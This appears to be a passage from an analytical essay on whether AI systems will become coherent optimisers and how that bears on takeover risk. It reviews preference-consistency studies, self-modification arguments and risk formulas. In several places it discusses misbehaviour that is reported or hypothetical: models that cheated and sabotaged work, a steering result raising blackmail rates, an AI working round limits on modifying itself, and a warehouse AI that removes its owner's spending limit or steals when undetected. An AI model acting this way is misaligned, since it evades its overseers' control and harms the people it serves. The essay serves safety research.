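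The commenter thought that people often develop in this way. A student who crams the theorems in a textbook can solve more problems, but may not see how the new theorems relate to each other or to anything else she knows. A baby can do only a few things, and directs them fairly efficiently towards getting fed. An adult can do far more, but may take up acrobatics without connecting it to anything else in their life.

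The commenter also doubted that as people become more capable, their projects come to serve one grand purpose. People take up new projects without requiring them to fit the old ones, and capable AI systems might do the same. Ben expects something similar, but the commenter still thought advanced AI was extremely dangerous, for reasons that don't depend on coherence.

METR's horizons mostly measure absolute coherence. Preference cycles and conflicting probabilities are closer to failures of relative coherence, because a system could often do better by making the preferences and probabilities it already has consistent. Error-incoherence isn't quite a measure of either, since it can rise when a system becomes better organised and hardly ever fails.

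### Which results really conflict

Most of the apparent contradictions between these studies disappear when we replace "coherent" with what each researcher measured. Language models can simultaneously have fewer preference cycles, finish longer jobs, and have inconsistency account for a larger share of their errors.

The findings about reasoning also conflict less than they seem to. Ajayi and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, and found that it usually helped. Hägele and colleagues mainly compared attempts that happened to be long with ones that happened to be short. A person will probably do better if allowed to think before answering, even if the questions they think about longest are the ones they answer least consistently. Potash also compared longer and shorter reasoning about the same question, and found no difference in coherence. This comes closest to contradicting Hägele and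 colleagues, but Potash measured whether several estimates agreed, not whether wrong answers varied.

Mazeika and colleagues found that models become more coherent with scale, while Ajayi and colleagues found no steady gain. This disagreement is harder to explain away because both groups studied stated preferences and drew their statements from the same list. The ladder test involves finer distinctions, so perhaps large models have learned to rank very different outcomes consistently but not similar ones. If that is right, Ana could expect the remaining inconsistencies to disappear as models improve, and Ben could reply that there is little reason to expect this if the inconsistencies do little harm.

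None of these measurements tests the prediction Ana and Ben disagree about most. To test it, we would have to compare successive versions of the warehouse system across different jobs. We could check whether the amount it would spend to avoid an hour's delay when choosing carriers gets closer to the amount it would spend when scheduling loading, and whether it becomes more likely to exceed its budget to fill the shelves. Ben could accept the first change as better management, but the second would be evidence against his view.

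## Whether a system that reflects on its goals would make them coherent

Developers and customers mostly correct the inconsistencies that cost them something. A system that could examine its own preferences might go further, and remove conflicts that had never caused a loss and that nobody else knew about. The argument that capable AI systems will become coherent in this way needs four premises:

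1. The system notices that some of its preferences conflict.
2. It counts the conflict as a cost.
3. It can change its own preferences, or build a successor with different ones.
4. Its changes bring it closer to consistency.

A system that pursues its goals loosely might turn itself into a coherent optimiser if it met all four conditions for long enough. If it failed any of them, the pressure towards coherence would have to come from something other than the system's reflection on its goals.

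### Two statements of the argument

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) gave the classic argument that goal-seeking systems will tend to study and improve themselves, and that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. He called these tendencies drives and expected any sufficiently advanced system to have them, whatever its design, unless someone deliberately counteracted them.

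*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about the paper, uses the example of a robot that plays chess. If the robot improves its software, it will play better from then on. But a careless change might also alter its goal from then on, so it has a reason to understand itself thoroughly before changing anything. It also has a reason to make its goals explicit, so that later versions make changes that serve the same goals. Suppose its makers want it to play checkers as well, but never decided how many games of checkers are worth one game of chess. The robot needs an answer whenever it has to choose between them, and a utility function would supply one.

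Omohundro thought that a system's irrationality often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational on their own. The warehouse system had such a conflict when it judged carriers by speed and the loading schedule by cost. Competitors and natural selection can remove these conflicts, but only those that a rival is already exploiting. A system that examines itself can look for every weakness it might have. This would give Ana a reason to expect reflection to correct inconsistencies that training does not remove.

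Omohundro made one qualification, that the system would remove its irrationalities if doing so didn't use too many resources. Later slides from his website put more weight on this. Self-Aware Systems' *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) describes full rationality as requiring too many resources. *Minds Making Minds* (2011) only conjectures that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best rational mind their computing resources allow.

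The talk also relied on the claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, which Thornley denies. If he is right, a system with a preferential gap could search itself for weaknesses and find no need to repair the gap.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more recent version in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect sufficiently capable AI systems to notice and resolve conflicts among their preferences. They are mainly answering people who hope that a system with bad goals will notice and correct them. They reply that a system can judge its preferences only by the preferences it already has. If it wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall, it will find on reflection that having this goal leads to more giant cheesecakes, so it will approve of the goal.

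Yudkowsky and Soares think a system that modifies itself for long enough will probably settle into a "reflective equilibrium", in which its core preferences hardly change any more. Those preferences might be coherent by then, but they might also still conflict, either because the system has no preference against the remaining conflicts or because removing them would have more drawbacks than benefits.

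### Noticing a conflict

Grace's house-tidier fails the first premise because none of its thousands of reflexes checks whether the others fit together. *The Road to Wanting*, also on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests why such systems might not last. A wasp can handle more kinds of problems than a thermostat, and animals that learn from experience and behave as though they want things can handle still more. But evolution produced those animals by replacing some animals with others, and no wasp had to examine its own habits. So the comparison suggests only that developers will replace the house-tidier with something more flexible.

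A language model is in a better position because it can discuss its own choices, but it can notice that two choices conflict only if it has information about both. In Potash's test, each estimate came from a separate conversation, so no model could compare its conflicting answers. The warehouse system would also need a record of what it paid to save an hour on the road and what it refused to pay at the loading bay, and a reason to compare them.

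### Counting the conflict as a cost

Grace doubts whether an incoherent creature has its own reason to reform. The agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A illustrates this doubt. It can become consistent by giving up any one of these preferences, but it will then make some choices that its old self would have thought wrong. The cycle gives no basis for choosing which preference to give up, or for giving up any. The agent has a reason to reform only because it also cares about something else, such as the dollars it keeps losing.

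People who reflect on their preferences don't always want to make them consistent. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In each choice, the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets comes out of a hat.

| Ticket | Gamble A | Gamble B | Gamble C | Gamble D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | Nothing |
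| 2 to 11 | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| 12 to 100 | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Between A and B, many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain. Between C and D, many of the same people choose D, because a 10 per cent chance of 5 million dollars seems better than an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. But no utility function allows both choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, and let u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning 1 million and 5 million dollars. Then:

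choosing A over B requires u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5), which means 0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5)

choosing D over C requires 0.10 × u(5) > 0.11 × u(1)

These can't both be true, as the table shows. Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, because A and B pay the same on those tickets, as do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so someone who chooses A and D violates the independence condition.

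Allais thought these choices were reasonable and that the theory was wrong. Leonard Savage, who proved one of the theorems that Thornley discusses, at first made the same choices as most people in a version with smaller prizes. After setting out the gambles as numbered tickets, he decided he had made a mistake and switched from D to C. Both men understood the conflict, but only Savage considered it an error. An AI system that noticed such a conflict could react in either way, and we can't tell which from the argument from reflection.

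Some of what looks like incoherence in people involves no conflict. In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the person who doubted that people's projects come to serve one grand purpose was told that failing to connect two activities is different from working against yourself. If you learn some algebra without relating it to the rest of your mathematics, you miss an opportunity but do no harm. If you keep making and abandoning the same commitment, you waste your own effort. Reflection gives you a much stronger reason to change the second habit than the first. It could therefore stop the warehouse system from swapping brands of shelving and still leave it with dozens of unrelated projects.

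The commenter who wrote that reply also pointed out that becoming coherent takes effort that a system could use to pursue its goals. Suppose the shelving swaps cost 2 dollars a day, and finding and fixing their cause would cost 5,000 dollars. The repair would take 2,500 days, or nearly seven years, to pay for itself. If the same system ran 1,000 warehouses, the repair would pay for itself in two and a half days. The commenter expected systems with unbounded goals to put more effort into coherence at the start. This fits the arithmetic, since a system that plans to run everything has more to gain from each repair. But a system with modest goals might reasonably leave many of its inconsistencies alone.

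### Changing itself

Today's AI systems hardly meet the third premise. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model's knowledge of its own weights to a person's knowledge of their own neurons. They expect this to change eventually, perhaps because AI systems will learn to edit their own weights or to build a successor that can understand itself. A language-model agent that keeps its instructions in a text file can already edit that file, but doing so doesn't change its weights.

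Omohundro doubted that developers could prevent a powerful system from modifying itself. If they gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, for instance, it might build another program to do the computations it couldn't do itself. This assumes that the system already has a goal that self-modification would serve, and pursues it persistently enough to look for a way round the revulsion. So the argument applies much better to a system that is already nearly a coherent optimiser than to one that pursues its goals loosely.

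The best answer to the evidence from human beings is that software may be much easier to modify than a brain. Someone who wants to stop being afraid of small losses may need years of practice. A program could copy itself, change the copy, test it on thousands of choices and delete it if the results were bad. If the change worked, every other copy could adopt it. So how long people have lived with the Allais paradox is weak evidence of how long an AI system would take to remove a similar conflict once it tried to.

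But a neural network can't edit its preferences one at a time, because they aren't stored separately. Training on one narrow task can change behaviour on many others, as it did with the models that learned to cheat and then sabotaged work. A system that retrained itself to correct its shelving habit might also change how it treated its suppliers. It could test for side effects it had thought of, but it would find the others only by luck.

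A system might also decline to improve itself even when it could do so easily. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems capable of self-improvement would have very good reasons not to attempt it, because an improved AI would threaten the unimproved original just as smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. Omohundro had a similar worry, that a careless change could ruin everything a system was trying to achieve, but he concluded only that the system would be careful.

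Salib's argument is most convincing for large increases in ability. A version of the warehouse system that had merely stopped swapping shelves would pose little threat to the previous version. The argument also applies only to a system that cares about its own future or the future of its goals, and a loosely goal-pursuing system may not care about either very consistently.

### A repair that leaves the cycle in place

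Even a system that wants to be consistent, and can change itself, may choose a change that doesn't help. Grace imagines an entity that ranks fruit like this:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

One day it realises that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears. It prefers oranges when it compares the two directly. But it also prefers pears to apples, and apples to bananas, which it likes exactly as much as oranges, so by that route pears come out ahead. It tries to settle the matter by valuing oranges and pears equally:

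apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

The entity's preferences still form a cycle after the change. Grace calls them exactly as incoherent as the old ones, though a trader would make slightly less money from them. Suppose the entity will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one it prefers, and will swap fruits it likes equally for nothing. Trading an apple for a pear, then an orange, then a banana, then an apple again cost it three pennies before the change and costs it two now.

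Other changes would have worked. The entity makes four comparisons, and it could change any one of them in two ways, for example from "better" to "equal" or "worse". Of these eight changes, four leave a cycle and four remove it. These are the four that remove it:

| Change | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Prefer bananas to apples | Bananas and oranges equal, pears, apples |
| Prefer oranges to bananas | Oranges, pears, apples, bananas |
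| Prefer pears to oranges | Pears, apples, bananas and oranges equal |
| Prefer apples to pears | Apples, bananas and oranges equal, pears |

Grace thinks unhelpful changes are probably rarer than helpful ones, but says she doesn't know. Here they are equally common, which isn't much of an obstacle, because an entity that picked changes at random, checked the results and undid the failures would need about two attempts to find a helpful one.

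The table suggests a more serious difficulty with predicting the result. Each fruit comes first, or ties for first, in at least one of the four orders, and the original preferences don't single out any order as the right one. More complicated cases may not have a best answer either. niplav (2023) used seven criteria to compare two methods of making inconsistent preferences consistent, and found that two of the criteria were incompatible, so no method could satisfy all seven.

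One reply to Grace is that single steps don't matter much, because an AI system could take a great many of them very quickly. It would be stupid to keep cycling through the same states, so the system would soon reach one it didn't want to change. According to this reply, the system would then have to look coherent to itself, and therefore also to us, since it is cleverer than we are. It is plausible that the system would reach such a state, but it doesn't follow that it would look coherent. Allais, who was cleverer than most people, was content with choices that no utility function could represent. A system might also see that some conflicts remained and decide that they did too little harm to be worth fixing.

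### Which preferences would survive

Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to think the warehouse system might lose its aversion to breaking the law if it reformed its goals. Ben would have little to fear if reform only made the system less conflicted, because it would keep that aversion along with its interest in full shelves. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of curiosity, which they describe as a rough substitute for calculating how much new information would be worth. A system that had a curious impulse but wasn't fond of it might decide it had outgrown the impulse and do the calculation instead.

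The system's aversion to breaking the law could disappear in the same way. If it avoids theft only because theft tends to lead to fines and lost customers, it no longer needs a general rule against theft once it can estimate those losses accurately. It would steal when it expected to get away with it. This would make it much more like a coherent optimiser, and more like the machine Ana expects.

But the argument only covers preferences that the system treats as means to something else. If it cares about obeying the law for its own sake, then by Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning it will want to go on caring, just as the baker of giant cheesecakes wants to go on baking. They think it unlikely that developers will instil such values reliably, and they point out that small differences at the start could lead to very different results after reflection. That is a reason to be unsure what the system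 would end up wanting, but it doesn't show that the interest in full shelves would usually override its other preferences.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe how people's values change in untidy ways. Someone who drives to the same shop a hundred times for groceries may become fond of the route itself. This adds a new preference without resolving any conflict between old ones. If AI systems changed in similar ways, they could acquire new inconsistencies while removing old ones.

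### What language models do so far

Language models show some of the traits that reflection would require. Jhaveri and colleagues cite studies in which larger models were more aware of their own dispositions, which would help a system notice conflicts among its goals. They also cite 2026 work by Douglas and colleagues in which models appeared to favour coherent identities when these were available. This is weak evidence of a preference for consistency, but a system could have a coherent identity and still have conflicting preferences, just as a convincing character in a novel can be torn between two careers.

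These identities also drift during long sessions. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a finding by Lu and colleagues that models complied more readily with harmful requests the further they had moved from their usual character. They also describe a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened a pattern of internal activity associated with desperation, and the model's rate of choosing blackmail in a test rose from 22 to 72 per cent. Jhaveri and colleagues argue that this happened without any change in the model's goals or its understanding of the situation.

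This instability makes it harder to predict what reflection would do. A system whose choices depend so heavily on its current state might resolve the same conflict one way after a success and another way after a series of failures. If it wrote the result into its permanent instructions, a temporary state would have a lasting effect. But the researchers produced the large change in blackmail by intervening inside the network, and Jhaveri and colleagues note that naturally arising states are weaker.

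Asking a model what it would change about itself reveals little. In the summer of 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different. Its reply listed better memory and understanding of earlier conversations, and a better grasp of ambiguity and emotion. They gave the answer almost no weight, because language models will also output claims that they are hungry. The reply also described new abilities and didn't mention any conflict among the model's preferences.

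None of these studies let a model examine its own preferences, revise them, and then act on the revised ones. Reasoning before answering makes some models' stated preferences more consistent, but a model that reasons about two options isn't necessarily examining its preferences. A better experiment could start from the ladder test that Ajayi and colleagues used. Researchers could show a model the sequences it had failed, ask whether it wanted to change anything, let it write instructions for its own later sessions, and then repeat the test with new ladders. If the model declined to change anything, the second premise would have failed. If it wrote new instructions but its results didn't improve, the third or fourth premise would have failed.

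### Self-modification, or an economy of many systems

The same reply to Grace suggests that the whole dispute depends on how advanced systems will come about. If a single system becomes far more intelligent than people by rapidly modifying itself, it will probably be a utility maximiser. If many imperfect systems in a large economy instead help build newer versions of one another, coherence arguments may matter less than what buyers want. Buyers care about trust and reliability, which may favour systems with less agency. The second possibility seems more likely if AI improves gradually.

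This proposal is useful because it is about events people could observe, but it probably isn't a crux for everybody. Someone who agreed with Allais could expect rapid self-modification and still doubt that it would end in a utility maximiser. Someone who thinks customers will reward ruthless systems could expect coherent optimisers to emerge from an ordinary economy.

The two possibilities also overlap, since a company might ask the warehouse system to design its own successor and have an engineer approve the changes. Self-Aware Systems lists researchers who shape AI systems alongside self-improving systems that shape their successors, because in both cases one system shapes another for a purpose. The important question for Ana and Ben is whose preferences decide which features of the old system count as flaws.

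Suppose the warehouse system proposes a successor without a spending limit, because the limit sometimes leaves shelves empty. This may be a sensible repair by the system's standards, but the owner wanted the limit and would reject the change if she noticed it. She could check three proposed changes a year, but with 3,000 a day she would probably have to rely on another AI system to identify the ones that mattered.

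## Whether settling the matter would change estimates of the risk

Suppose Ana convinces Ben that the warehouse system and its successors will become coherent optimisers. Ben may be alarmed. But if he already thought a muddled AI was about as dangerous as a single-minded one, he will have changed his prediction about these systems without changing his estimate of the risk. People can therefore have a real disagreement about coherence even if settling it wouldn't change how dangerous any of them thinks AI is.

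### Four numbers

A simple formula shows when coherence would matter:

risk = w × [s × d1 + (1 − s) × d2]

Here w is the chance that advanced systems pursue goals at least loosely, and s is the chance that, if they do, they become coherent optimisers. The chance of catastrophe is d1 if they become coherent optimisers and d2 if they don't.

The figures in this table are invented. They set w at 0.9 and d1 at 0.5.

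| | s = 0.1 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| d2 = 0.05 | 9% | 37% |
| d2 = 0.45 | 41% | 44% |

The first entry, for instance, is 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 9 per cent. Someone who accepts the top row should care a great deal about whether AI systems become coherent, because the answer could quadruple their estimate, while someone who accepts the bottom row could lose the argument with Ana completely and revise theirs by only 3 percentage points.

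Changing s changes the risk by w × (change in s) × (d1 − d2). So coherence is a crux only for people who think loosely goal-pursuing systems are much safer than coherent optimisers. It also matters less to anyone who shares Shah's doubt that intelligence brings any goals with it, since that doubt lowers w.

The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by systems that pursue no goals, and it assumes that all advanced systems turn out alike. It also doesn't separate coherence pressure from other routes to a coherent optimiser. If Ben already expects a rival company to build one from scratch, s is high for that reason alone, and evidence that coherence pressure is strong will hardly change his estimate.

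### Accidents in place of a takeover

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) gives the clearest case for the top row. He distinguishes an AI that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues no consistent goal. The first could threaten human existence, for example by overthrowing governments to make more paperclips. The second creates risks more like industrial accidents or misinformation. He expects the second kind of failure, so he concludes that people should worry less about extinction caused by errors in an AI's values.

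Hägele and colleagues found that AI errors become less consistent on longer tasks. The blog post about their research illustrates this with an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

There are two reasons to think such a system is less likely to cause a catastrophe. Taking over the world would presumably require many steps, and the poetry lover might not complete them. Its copies would also fail in different ways. If 1,000 copies of the warehouse system make unrelated mistakes, such as ordering too much cement or losing a lorry, the rest carry on, whereas they would all push in the same direction at once if they were all trying to control the road network.

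Sohl-Dickstein adds that incoherence is less likely to take people by surprise. A coherent system with slightly wrong goals might cooperate until its interests conflicted with ours, whereas incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development. This is only partly reassuring, because developers who know that a system is erratic can expect accidents but can't predict when or where they will happen, and they may sell it anyway if it usually works.

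Grace's picture of AI systems that just do their jobs, such as making Walmart profitable, is even more optimistic, because the systems don't have to be erratic to be safe. She imagines a world much like the present one, where nobody can easily tell what any participant's utility function is and few participants ever do anything shocking. She offers this as a way the basic argument could fail, but doesn't predict that it will happen.

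Someone can accept that incoherent systems are safer and still be alarmed. One commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes multiplying intelligence by coherence and calling the result general competence. The commenter argues that systems without much coherence would struggle both to take over the world and to compete in the marketplace, so developers will select against them. On this view, d2 may be low but s is high. The commenter also expects the first advanced systems to be about as messy as people, and hopes that humanity can use them to get through the most dangerous period.

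### Amoebas and anthills

Other replies to Sohl-Dickstein reject the top row. In the longest, the commenter argues that greater coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing harm. A person is far less consistent than an amoeba, in the sense that an amoeba has few options and nearly always does what suits it, but people still kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down the drain. The commenter adds that the United States Congress comes near the bottom of a ranking by coherence, yet the laws it passes still bind everyone.

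This is slightly unfair to Sohl-Dickstein, who never said that incoherent systems were harmless. And although we kill amoebas constantly, we haven't come close to wiping them out. A better example for the commenter's purpose is the extinction of large mammals on most continents, which didn't require any hunter to plan it. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the participants most concerned about AI cited those mammals as an example of how the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species.

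If we grant that incoherence makes a powerful system somewhat less dangerous than it would otherwise be, the commenter's harder question is how fast incoherence must grow to cancel the growth in power. The commenter compares a more powerful AI to an insurance company that hopes to avoid a ruinous year by selling more policies. If the company goes from 100 independent policies to 10,000, its results become ten times steadier as a percentage of its business, but the typical swing in dollars becomes ten times larger. Similarly, a more powerful AI might waste a larger share of its efforts while its worst accidents became more destructive.

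Existing estimates of an AI's power may already account for its incoherence. If a forecaster judges what a system could do by what it has done, the estimate includes the resulting losses, and subtracting them would count them twice.

A third reply is that we should ask how much a system influences its surroundings. Humans may be a mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which would hardly appear if nobody were trying to build them. On this view, worries about misaligned AI require only that systems be good at pursuing objectives, even if the objectives aren't simple and the systems aren't single-minded.

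The commenter who distinguished relative from absolute coherence under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar case without using the word "coherence". The commenter argues that anything with values has opinions about what the world should be like. If you live next to an anthill and are more capable than the colony, the ants' opinions about what should happen there won't matter for long, and humanity would be in the ants' position with advanced AI. The commenter puts the chance that no human future survives at over 80 per cent if anyone builds human-level AI soon, and expects disaster even if the first system to surpass humans is very incoherent in the relative sense.

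The anthill example shows why d2 could be high, but the conclusion follows only if the ants are in the way. Many anthills survive next to people who are too busy to notice them. The commenter would presumably reply that a growing civilisation eventually needs the land.

### Two kinds of incoherent system

Part of this argument is over the meaning of "incoherent". Sohl-Dickstein's incoherent AI undermines itself and can't stick to a purpose, whereas the incoherent agents in the replies, human beings and Congress, stick to some purposes for decades. Both kinds count as loosely goal-pursuing systems, as does Grace's house-tidier made of reflexes, but they are unlikely to be equally dangerous.

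So a forecaster needs more than one value of d2. Sohl-Dickstein could accept that a civilisation of AI systems as well organised as human society, and much more capable, might displace us, and the commenters could accept that an AI power plant operator that reads poetry would not. They would still disagree about which of these advanced AI will resemble. That is a disagreement about how much coherence to expect, although neither side has to expect a coherent optimiser.

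Loosely organised systems might also displace humans slowly, without any system planning it. Grace thinks that AI systems only mildly better than people with good tools could still outcompete them, though it would take longer. The systems themselves might not gain much from this, she argues, because their owners would collect the earnings, they might not be legally allowed to own property, and employers would hesitate to rely on workers whose values they couldn't check. But she accepts that AI systems could take power in the long run if they kept improving and nothing else changed. In that case, d2 depends at least as much on laws and habits as on the systems' internal workings.

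### Coherence that lasts long enough

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, takes a position between the two rows in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He criticises the assumption that an AI must pursue a single, coherent, narrow goal. He says his company's research has found that models are much more complicated, with a wide range of humanlike motivations picked up from their training text. He therefore rejects the first-principles argument that AI will inevitably, or even probably, seek power.

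But Amodei keeps what he calls a more moderate version of the worry. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours, and that some of these will be coherent, focused and persistent, and some will be destructive. A model might have absorbed too many stories about AI rebellions, or have concluded that it is playing a video game where the goal is to eliminate everyone else. These examples don't require the model to desire power or to have had the same aim last week.

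Suppose, with invented figures, that a model behaves strangely in one task out of 1,000, that one in 100 of these behaviours is persistent, and that one in 100 of the persistent ones is destructive. Persistent, destructive behaviour would then occur in one task in 10 million, or about once a day if the model's copies carry out 10 million tasks a day. Nearly all of these episodes might come to nothing, but coherent misbehaviour can happen often even if its rate per task is low.

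Amodei says that AI systems stay coherent for longer as they become more capable, because longer tasks require it. If he is right about the danger, people should ask how long a system can pursue one aim, whether or not its aims fit together over its whole working life. Ben could be right that the warehouse system will never develop a single ranking of all outcomes, and still have reason to fear what it might do if it pursued a harmful aim for a week.

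### How strong, how high and how soon

Even people who accept the top row need to know how strong coherence pressure is and how far up Grace's spectrum a system must be before disaster becomes likely. Nobody has measured either. Grace treats this as a second gap in the basic argument, which works only if the pressure pushes systems past that level within the period we care about.

Grace describes how the world might look if AI systems didn't become goal-directed enough to be dangerous. In her scenario, many systems are vaguely agentic and cause few problems, and a few are at least as agentic as people but make up a small part of the economy. Nobody has ever seen an incoherent AI make itself more coherent, and customers mostly want systems that turn inputs into outputs without trying to affect the world. The growth of language-model agents since 2022 has made that last detail less likely,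 but it isn't evidence of how goal-directed a system must be to be dangerous.

The estimated level of risk may also change. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that more intelligent systems might be less coherent yet more effective. He treats effective capability as roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction applied coherently.

Suppose a takeover would need 500 units of effective capability, on an invented scale, and the warehouse system applies 30 per cent of its capability coherently. Suppose coherence pressure raises that share by 2 percentage points a year.

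| Total capability | Coherent fraction needed for 500 units | Time for the pressure to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 80% | 25 years |
| 1,250 | 40% | 5 years |
| 2,500 | 20% | None, since the system is already past it |

In the last row, the system becomes dangerous without becoming more coherent, so Ana would be wrong about the pressure and Ben would be wrong about the danger. This also affects Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that people should start to worry if intelligence and coherence begin to rise together. By his own formula, the danger could grow while coherence was falling, as long as total capability grew faster than coherence fell. He recommends measuring effective capability directly, which seems better.

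The 500 units required wouldn't stay fixed either. Grace argues that an advanced AI should be compared with people who have the latest AI tools, who would be harder to overpower. She also thinks that human power comes mostly from the accumulated knowledge and coordination of whole societies. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. If the requirement rose as fast as the systems' capability, the coherent fraction they needed would stay at 80 per cent, and the strength of the pressure would matter again.

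Timing explains much of the disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues studied. Their concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. (All figures from the study are medians.) But when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing, the concerned group answered 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A sceptic of this kind could accept that a weak coherence pressure will eventually have all the effects Ana describes, and still hardly revise a forecast that stops at 2100.

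### What the system would be coherent about

More coherence could also make a system better at pursuing something harmless. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes the usual worry, which is that dangerous long-term goals give a system reason to seek power and undermine the safeguards around it. Grace points out that a player who cares most about winning her current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. Greater coherence would make her waste even less time on anything else.

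Suppose the warehouse system's only goal is to have the shelves as full as possible tonight. If buying the road network would take six months, a perfectly coherent version wouldn't buy it. But it would also fail to order stock for next week, so its owner would soon want a system that planned further ahead. Grace accepts that customers will want some foresight, but notes that people rarely plan a century in advance, so demand for very distant goals may be limited.

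How much protection short-term goals give depends on how quickly a system could take control. Taking control would be useless to a system with a one-year goal if it took 30 years, but might be worthwhile if it took a weekend.

The goals might also be good enough. Grace observes that people's values differ, and that many people with bad values behave acceptably because it is in their interest. An AI with values inside the human range might be no worse for us than other people. She thinks training could get that close, since image models that learn human faces from examples almost never leave out the nose. But she worries about a system that only pretends to have learned the values in its training. If the warehouse system really shares its owner's dislike of theft, making it more coherent should make it more reliably honest.

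These possibilities lower d1. If d1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1, with w at 0.9 and d2 at 0.05, raising s from 0.1 to 0.8 increases the risk only from 5 per cent to 8 per cent. So coherence may not be a crux for an optimist who thinks both kinds of system are fairly safe, or for a pessimist who thinks neither is.

### What forecasters have estimated

The best-known attempt to divide the risk into steps is by Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. Carlsmith published their answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

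| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build powerful, agentic AI | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to make such systems aligned than to make misaligned ones that are still attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 25% |
| This disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
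| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave 1 per cent as their overall answer, although multiplying their separate estimates gives only about 0.2 per cent.

They were more confident than Carlsmith that agentic AI would be possible and that people would have reason to build it, yet they thought catastrophe much less likely. If Carlsmith adopted their first three figures and kept his last three, his estimate would double to about 10 per cent. If he kept his first three and adopted their last three, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent. Their lower estimate therefore comes from their last three figures, not from doubt that anyone will build agents.

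They might still disagree about coherence. Carlsmith counts a system as agentic if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and a system that pursues goals only loosely can do that. A superforecaster could have given a low figure for the fourth or fifth premise because they expected such systems to stay that way, or because they trusted governments to respond in time. The table doesn't show which reason a forecaster had, and it contains no estimate of the risk from systems that aren't agentic.

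Rosenberg and colleagues came slightly closer when they found that the two groups disagreed about how commonly AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. But a system could have such a goal and pursue it only weakly, so that estimate also combines several of the numbers in the formula.

Individual reactions are no easier to interpret. A reader of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, whose estimate of doom varied between 0.1 and 10 per cent, reported that Sohl-Dickstein's argument hadn't materially changed it. One reason was that they doubted superintelligent AI would be incoherent. This doubt is about s, and the reader might have changed their estimate a great deal if the argument had convinced them.

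Asking forecasters for d1 and d2 directly would be easy, and Rosenberg and colleagues' method of grading cruxes shows what we could learn from the answers. In one of their examples, a person puts the risk at 25 per cent and would change this to 6 per cent if a certain event happened and to 30 per cent if it didn't.

Suppose two forecasters both put w at 0.9 and s at 0.5, and both estimate the risk at about 25 per cent. The first puts d1 at 0.5 and d2 at 0.05. The second thinks catastrophe is equally likely either way, and puts both at 0.275. The first would raise their estimate to 45 per cent if they learned that advanced systems would become coherent optimisers, and lower it to 4.5 per cent if they learned the opposite. The second would stay at about 25 per cent in both cases.

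In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call a question like this a divergent crux, because people can expect to disagree more once they know the answer. These two forecasters had no disagreement to explain, so they might never have argued about coherence. Either answer would leave them about 20 percentage points apart.
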